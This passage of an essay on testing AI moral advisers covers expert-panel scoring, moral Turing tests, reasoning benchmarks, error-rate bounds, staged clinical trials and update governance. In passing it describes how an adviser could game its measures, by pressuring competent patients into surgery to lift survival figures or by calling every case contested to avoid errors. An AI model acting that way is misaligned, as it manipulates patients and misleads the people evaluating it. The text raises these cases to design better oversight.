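A score that a system gives itself is even weaker evidence. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser made of several language models. Its best configuration averaged about 4.8 for both consistency and justifiability, but those scores came from within the system, which includes its own "measurement agent". They may help developers compare versions, but a flaw in how the models handle ethics could distort the advice and the score in the same way.

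To check the third claim, testers have to count both the verdicts an update corrects and those it spoils. An update that raises a system's score from 88 to 90 out of 100 might have corrected two verdicts and changed nothing else, or corrected twelve and spoiled ten. A spoiled verdict matters most where experts had long agreed.

### Scoring verdicts when experts disagree

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' ethical competence. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues object to relying on reference answers because reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer.

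But some moral questions do have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. If a lucid adult understands what a flu vaccination is for and declines it, nobody should hold her down. Testers can handle both kinds of case by sorting them first. Suppose nine experts independently judge 100 cases, agree unanimously on 60 and split five to four on the other 40. Three systems then take the test:

| System | Settled cases | Contested cases | Average agreement with an expert |
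|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 60 right | Always sides with the majority | 82% |
| B | All 60 right | Always sides with the minority | 78% |
| C | 55 right, 5 wrong | Always sides with the majority | 77% |

No system could score above 82 per cent, because the experts don't agree with one another more than that. B and C look almost equally good on average, but this hides the most important difference between them. Each of B's verdicts had the support of at least four of the nine experts, while all nine rejected five of C's. Testers should report separately on the cases where the experts agree, and count any error there as serious.

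In the contested cases, a surgeon mainly needs to know that experts disagree and why. Testers could ask experts on each side whether the system had stated their reasons fairly. They would also have to count how often the system reported a disagreement that didn't exist, because otherwise it could avoid every error by calling every case contested.

Unanimous experts can still be wrong. Nine healthy doctors, for example, might all underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities. A panel judging cases in which patients refuse amputation should include people who have lost a limb, and a lawyer who can identify cases the law has already decided.

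### Moral Turing tests

The philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a test that needs no answer key. In their moral Turing test, judges read moral discourse from a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers, so Allen and his colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which judges pick the more moral set of answers.

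Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both the comparative test and the imitation test. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course had written the other. Before learning this, people rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. Afterwards, they identified its passages more often than chance, so it failed the imitation test, perhaps because its answers seemed better.

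Such tests let judges who disagree about moral theory compare two answers, and hiding the source removes any prejudice against machines. They also don't require anyone to settle whether a machine understands morality. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* explores the test from an "as if" perspective. That is enough for a hospital, which needs good advice whichever philosophy of mind is right.

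The objections are stronger, at least against the imitation version. That version rewards a machine for passing as human, so a program might do best by copying a tired doctor's impatience. It also tests conversation, while Thomas and Hussain (2023) argue in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that morality is mainly about actions. They note that Arnold and Scheutz also find the test insufficient for this reason. Dargasz's delivery robot illustrates the problem, since it derived the right duty and still pushed people off the bridge. Vijayaraghavan and Badea point out that a machine could pass by memorizing enough human-like answers and might still fail on a new case.

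Critics prefer to verify the system by designing a reasoning process that people can inspect and checking that it reliably determines what the machine does. Verification can expose a robot whose actions don't follow from its rules, but people still have to judge whether the rules are good. Testers should therefore keep the blind comparison and drop the imitation. They should also choose better judges and harder cases than Aharoni and colleagues, who included a passage explaining why it is wrong to rob a man at gunpoint, something few people need advice about.

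### Benchmarks that score the reasoning

Researchers have recently begun to grade language models on how they reason about a dilemma as well as on what they conclude. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks lead to different conclusions because they define moral competence differently.

The most ambitious is *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues. It has 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI either advises a person or must act by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. An answer gets credit for meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones, and its score is, in effect, the share of the total weight for which it gets credit.

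For the woman who refuses to have her gangrenous foot amputated, "asks whether the sedative affected her decision" might be worth +3, "considers her son's ability to nurse her" +2, and "suggests misleading her about the operation" −3. An answer would earn the last 3 points by not suggesting this, so one that asks about the sedative, leaves out the son and suggests misleading her would get 3 of the 8 points, or 38 per cent.

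Chiu and colleagues graded the written reasoning of 14 models. On average, the models met 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, 52.7 per cent of those for identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9 per cent of those for weighing considerations against one another. The scores had almost no correlation with the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so a hospital can't assume that a model that excels in those areas will reason well about a refusal.

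These scores look worse than they are. Experts wrote careful answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and those answers scored only 0.53 out of 1. Answers by other experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55. The similar results suggest that the criteria don't favour one verdict over another. But if a good expert essay gets about half marks, the score probably depends heavily on how many points an answer covers.

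Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates the models. They gave models the experts' own task, which was to write the marking criteria, and measured how much of the experts' criteria the models' lists captured. Some of their results for 100 dilemmas were:

| Model | Experts' criteria captured by the model's list | Score for an ordinary answer |
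|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently produce many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' lists or only in the experts', and found 2.26 times as many in the models'. GPT-5.4 helped make that count and also had the highest ratio, 4.44, so a different judge might have found a smaller gap.

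The results for the small models weaken the optimistic reading. Mistral 7B captured more of the experts' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers were far worse. A test that ranks Mistral above Gemini can't be measuring much of what makes moral advice good. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organizing them into an answer, and a surgeon at midnight needs an organized answer.

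They also found that 44 per cent of the experts' marking schemes broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting the schemes raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The wording of the criteria can change scores this much, so reaching a fixed score on such a benchmark should not be grounds for licensing a medical adviser.

Nearly all these tests also select the relevant facts for the model. A written dilemma mentions the sedative because it matters, but on a ward the sedative is one line in a drug chart, among dozens that don't matter. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in 69 that gave models a raw stream of information, and three that tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, concludes that existing evaluations may substantially overestimate models' moral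 reasoning because they remove the task of spotting what is relevant. Tests of a hospital adviser should use whole patient records, including some that lack the decisive fact.

A 2026 paper in *Nature*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes changing one detail of a case at a time. Some changes should be morally relevant and others not, and testers should also vary the wording and format (UAB Reporter, 2026). In one study the researchers cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. In the case of the woman who refuses surgery, the advice should stay the same if she refuses on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, but change if she can't say what will happen to her without it. Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks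 future ones might be.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

An adviser that is right 99 times in 100 will still fail 100 patients in every 10,000. To show that serious errors are rare, testers need many cases, even if the system makes no errors at all. If it errs with probability *p* on each independent case, the chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

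(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. A bound of 1 per cent requires 299 cases without an error. METHAD's whole collection contained 11 refusals of treatment. If the program had judged all 11 correctly without having learned from any of them, its true error rate could have been as high as 24 per cent.

A strict test will also fail some good systems. A system that errs once in 1,000 cases has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 299. Testers can reduce this risk by using 473 cases and allowing one error, which keeps the upper bound at 1 per cent and passes the same system about 92 per cent of the time.

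The test cases must be independent and resemble those the system will meet. Twenty variations on one refusal provide little more evidence than the original. Results for all patients may also hide a problem in a small group. If one refusal in 20 involves a patient who needs an interpreter, testers would have to collect about 6,000 consecutive refusals to get 300 such patients, or seek those patients out.

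Learning greatly increases the amount of testing needed, because a bound applies only to the version tested. If a system changed its rules every week and each version needed 300 new cases, experts would have to judge 15,600 cases a year. With three experts each spending 20 minutes on every case, that would take 15,600 hours of work. Four updates a year would take 1,200 hours.

Each new version needs fresh test cases, because developers who have seen which cases an earlier version failed can correct those verdicts without improving anything else. Even with fresh cases, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A version that errs 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-case test by luck, so if a developer submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one will pass is slightly better than even. Testers therefore need to know about every failed attempt.

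Readable rules make retesting easier. If a moral module uses ten yes-or-no facts, an engineer can run all 1,024 combinations through the old and new rules and list every verdict that changed. Experts then need to judge only those changes, as long as the part of the system that recognizes the facts stayed the same. Engineers can't make a comparable list for a retrained language model, because its possible inputs are practically endless.

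### From silent running to a randomized trial

A hospital can first run the system silently. The software reads real patients' notes and stores its advice, but the clinicians treating those patients don't see it. Experts later judge the same cases and compare their judgments with the advice. This shows whether the relevant facts reach the software in time, which no written dilemma can test, but not how people would respond to the advice.

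Withholding the software's advice from the surgeon also creates an ethical problem. If the software flags a sedative that she has missed, someone ought to tell her. An independent clinician could review the stored advice every day and warn her when a patient is in danger. The researchers would lose a few comparisons between her unaided decisions and the software's advice, but that loss is small compared with the risk to patients.

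In the next stage, a few clinicians use the advice under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers these early studies with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report, among other things, who the users were, how well they could work with the system, how often they departed from its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study.

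The last stage compares the system with usual practice in a randomized trial. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard guideline for reporting such trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they handled missing or poor-quality data, what expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and what they learned from analysing its errors. Both guidelines concern reporting, so a badly designed trial can still comply fully with them.

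A trial of moral advice should randomize whole wards rather than individual patients. A surgeon who learns from the software to check for sedatives will also check when she treats patients in the comparison group, which would make the software look less useful than it is.

The choice of outcome matters even more. Survival is the usual measure of success in emergency surgery, but an adviser could raise it by wearing down competent patients who refuse surgery until they give in. A better measure is whether staff assessed the patient's capacity when there was reason to, gave her the information she lacked, and respected her refusal if she was competent. Experts can judge this from the records without knowing which ward had the software.

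### What military exercises can test

Armed forces can't run a randomized trial of a system like the ethical governor in combat, so they rely heavily on exercises and simulations. In an exercise, organizers can dress role-players as fighters, farmers and wounded prisoners, cut the radio link, feed the system false reports, and count how often it blocks a strike that it should block. They can also plant bad advice to see whether tired operators notice it, and repeat a scenario after every software update.

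Exercises can exaggerate how well a system recognizes people. If an exercise has as many fighters as civilians and the software labels 95 per cent of each group correctly, about 95 per cent of the people it flags as fighters will be fighters. In the earlier example of a town with few fighters, the same software was right about only half of the people it flagged. Organizers should report the error rates for fighters and civilians separately and recalculate the share of correct flags for the places where commanders intend to use the system.

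An exercise also yields few independent cases. If a system makes no errors in 20 staged encounters, its error rate could still be 14 per cent. Simulations can supply thousands more cases, but only of situations a programmer imagined. Neither can reproduce an enemy who studies the system and starts moving ammunition in ambulances, or the fear of a medic who might really die. No exercise can show whether holding fire would have saved lives in a real battle, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

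The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) warns that AI systems may behave unpredictably in new environments or as they learn, and that testing and certifying them poses new challenges because it is difficult to interpret how they learn and decide. The ministry promises a legal review of every new weapon under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful. If the weapon keeps learning after the review, the version in the field may differ from the one the lawyers examined. The safest course would be to turn off learning during operations and review each later update as a new version.

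### Governing updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and install each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

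Such a plan suits technical changes to an ethical adviser, such as teaching it to read a new hospital's drug charts, because testers can specify in advance what counts as success. It suits changes to moral rules much less well, because a developer can't promise in advance to install whatever rule about family pressure the system later learns. A committee should review those changes one at a time. Some advisers may not need FDA authorization, since US law exempts certain software whose recommendations clinicians can check for themselves, but a hospital could still insist on such a plan.

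The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on high-risk systems. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, make it log events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

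Two provisions matter especially for systems that learn. Developers must have a system reassessed after a substantial modification, but changes that they specified in advance and that the original assessment covered don't count as substantial. Developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's output distorts what it later learns from. A moral adviser is unusually exposed to this. If it persuades the surgeon to accept a refusal, and her decision enters the training data as an expert verdict, the system is being trained on its own advice. The people who supply verdicts should therefore judge each case without seeing the advice.

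A useful log would record the facts the system extracted, the version of its rules, the rule that decided the case, the advice, and the clinician's judgment before and after seeing it. When a rule turns out to be bad, the hospital can restore the previous version and use the log to find every patient whose care the rule affected. Engineers may also have to remove later rules that depend on the bad one, and restoring the old rules cannot undo physical harm such as an amputation.

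Liu and Liu propose tying a system's permissions to such evidence. A hospital would keep a "safety case", a documented argument that links the authority it gives the software to evidence from that setting and to the remaining risks. If the conditions supporting that argument no longer held, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the software's actions. For example, a hospital that replaced its records system could stop the adviser from recommending capacity assessments, and let it only display the legal test, until somebody had checked that it still read the drug charts correctly.

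### A protocol for a treatment-refusal adviser

Suppose a developer has built an adviser for hospital staff whose adult patients refuse treatment. It can recommend accepting the refusal, assessing the patient's capacity to decide, giving the patient missing information, or calling an ethicist. A rule that learning can't alter prevents it from recommending treatment that a competent patient has refused. The clinician always makes the decision, and records her own view before seeing the advice.

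The protocol defines two critical errors for the adviser. The first is to recommend challenging a refusal that is plainly competent and informed. The second is to recommend accepting a refusal despite clear signs that the patient can't understand it, lacks important information or is under pressure. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real trial would adjust them to local conditions.

| Stage | What happens | Main measure | Stop if |
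|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen records | The adviser reads 950 complete records from hospitals that supplied no training data. Half could lead to each critical error | Critical errors; whether advice follows the facts it cites | It makes more than one critical error in either half |
| 2. Simulation | 80 clinicians, half with the adviser, handle actors playing patients. A quarter of the advice is wrong | Good decisions in each group; how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice | Clinicians with the adviser do no better than those without it |
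| 3. Silent running | The adviser reads the notes of real patients in four hospitals for six months | Refusals it misses; critical errors | It makes a second critical error, or often lacks the facts it needs |
| 4. Supervised use | An ethicist checks the advice on 100 refusals before clinicians see it | Advice the ethicist withholds; time taken; patients' accounts | The ethicist withholds more than five recommendations |
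| 5. Randomized trial | A random draw decides which wards get the adviser | Refusals that staff handled properly, as judged by a blinded panel | See the rules below |

The explanation test in stage 1 changes one fact at a time. Stage 2 is the best place to measure over-reliance because the researchers can plant wrong advice without putting a real patient at risk.

The size of the trial depends on the improvement it must detect. Suppose staff now handle 70 per cent of refusals properly, and the hospitals would consider 80 per cent worth paying for. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial would need about 290 refusals in each group if they were independent. But patients on one ward share the same staff, so their results are correlated. If each ward contributes *m* = 20 refusals and the correlation within wards is *ρ* = 0.05,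 the researchers must multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

That gives 566 refusals, or 29 wards, in each group.

A third group of wards should get a printed card with the same questions about capacity, information and pressure. Much of the software adviser's benefit may come from reminding busy people to ask these questions, and a card costs almost nothing. If the card raised proper handling to 75 per cent and the adviser raised it to 80, the researchers would need about 107 wards in each group to detect the difference. They might reasonably run a smaller trial, but then they couldn't claim that the adviser was better than the card.

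An independent committee monitors the trial and can stop it. The rules are:

- If staff treat a patient over her competent refusal after following the advice, every ward stops using the adviser until the committee has reviewed the case. A second such case ends the trial.
- The same applies if a patient dies or suffers serious harm after staff accepted a refusal on the adviser's recommendation without a capacity assessment that she clearly needed.
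- If staff handle refusals properly at least 10 percentage points less often for patients with interpreters, disabilities or psychiatric diagnoses than for others on the adviser's wards, and the gap is wider than on the comparison wards, the committee pauses the trial.
- If anyone changes the software without approval, the hospitals restore the tested version and analyse the affected patients separately.

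An adviser with a 1 per cent error rate would make about six critical errors in 580 refusals. The committee should expect some of these errors, and the clinicians' own first judgments are patients' main protection against them.

The adviser doesn't learn during the trial, so the result applies to a single version. After the trial, the developer can train a new version on the verdicts the panel gave during it. Both versions then judge another 950 unseen records and the locked set of settled cases. The hospitals install the new version only if it meets the stage 1 standard, does better than the old one on the new records, and changes no settled verdict without the panel's agreement.
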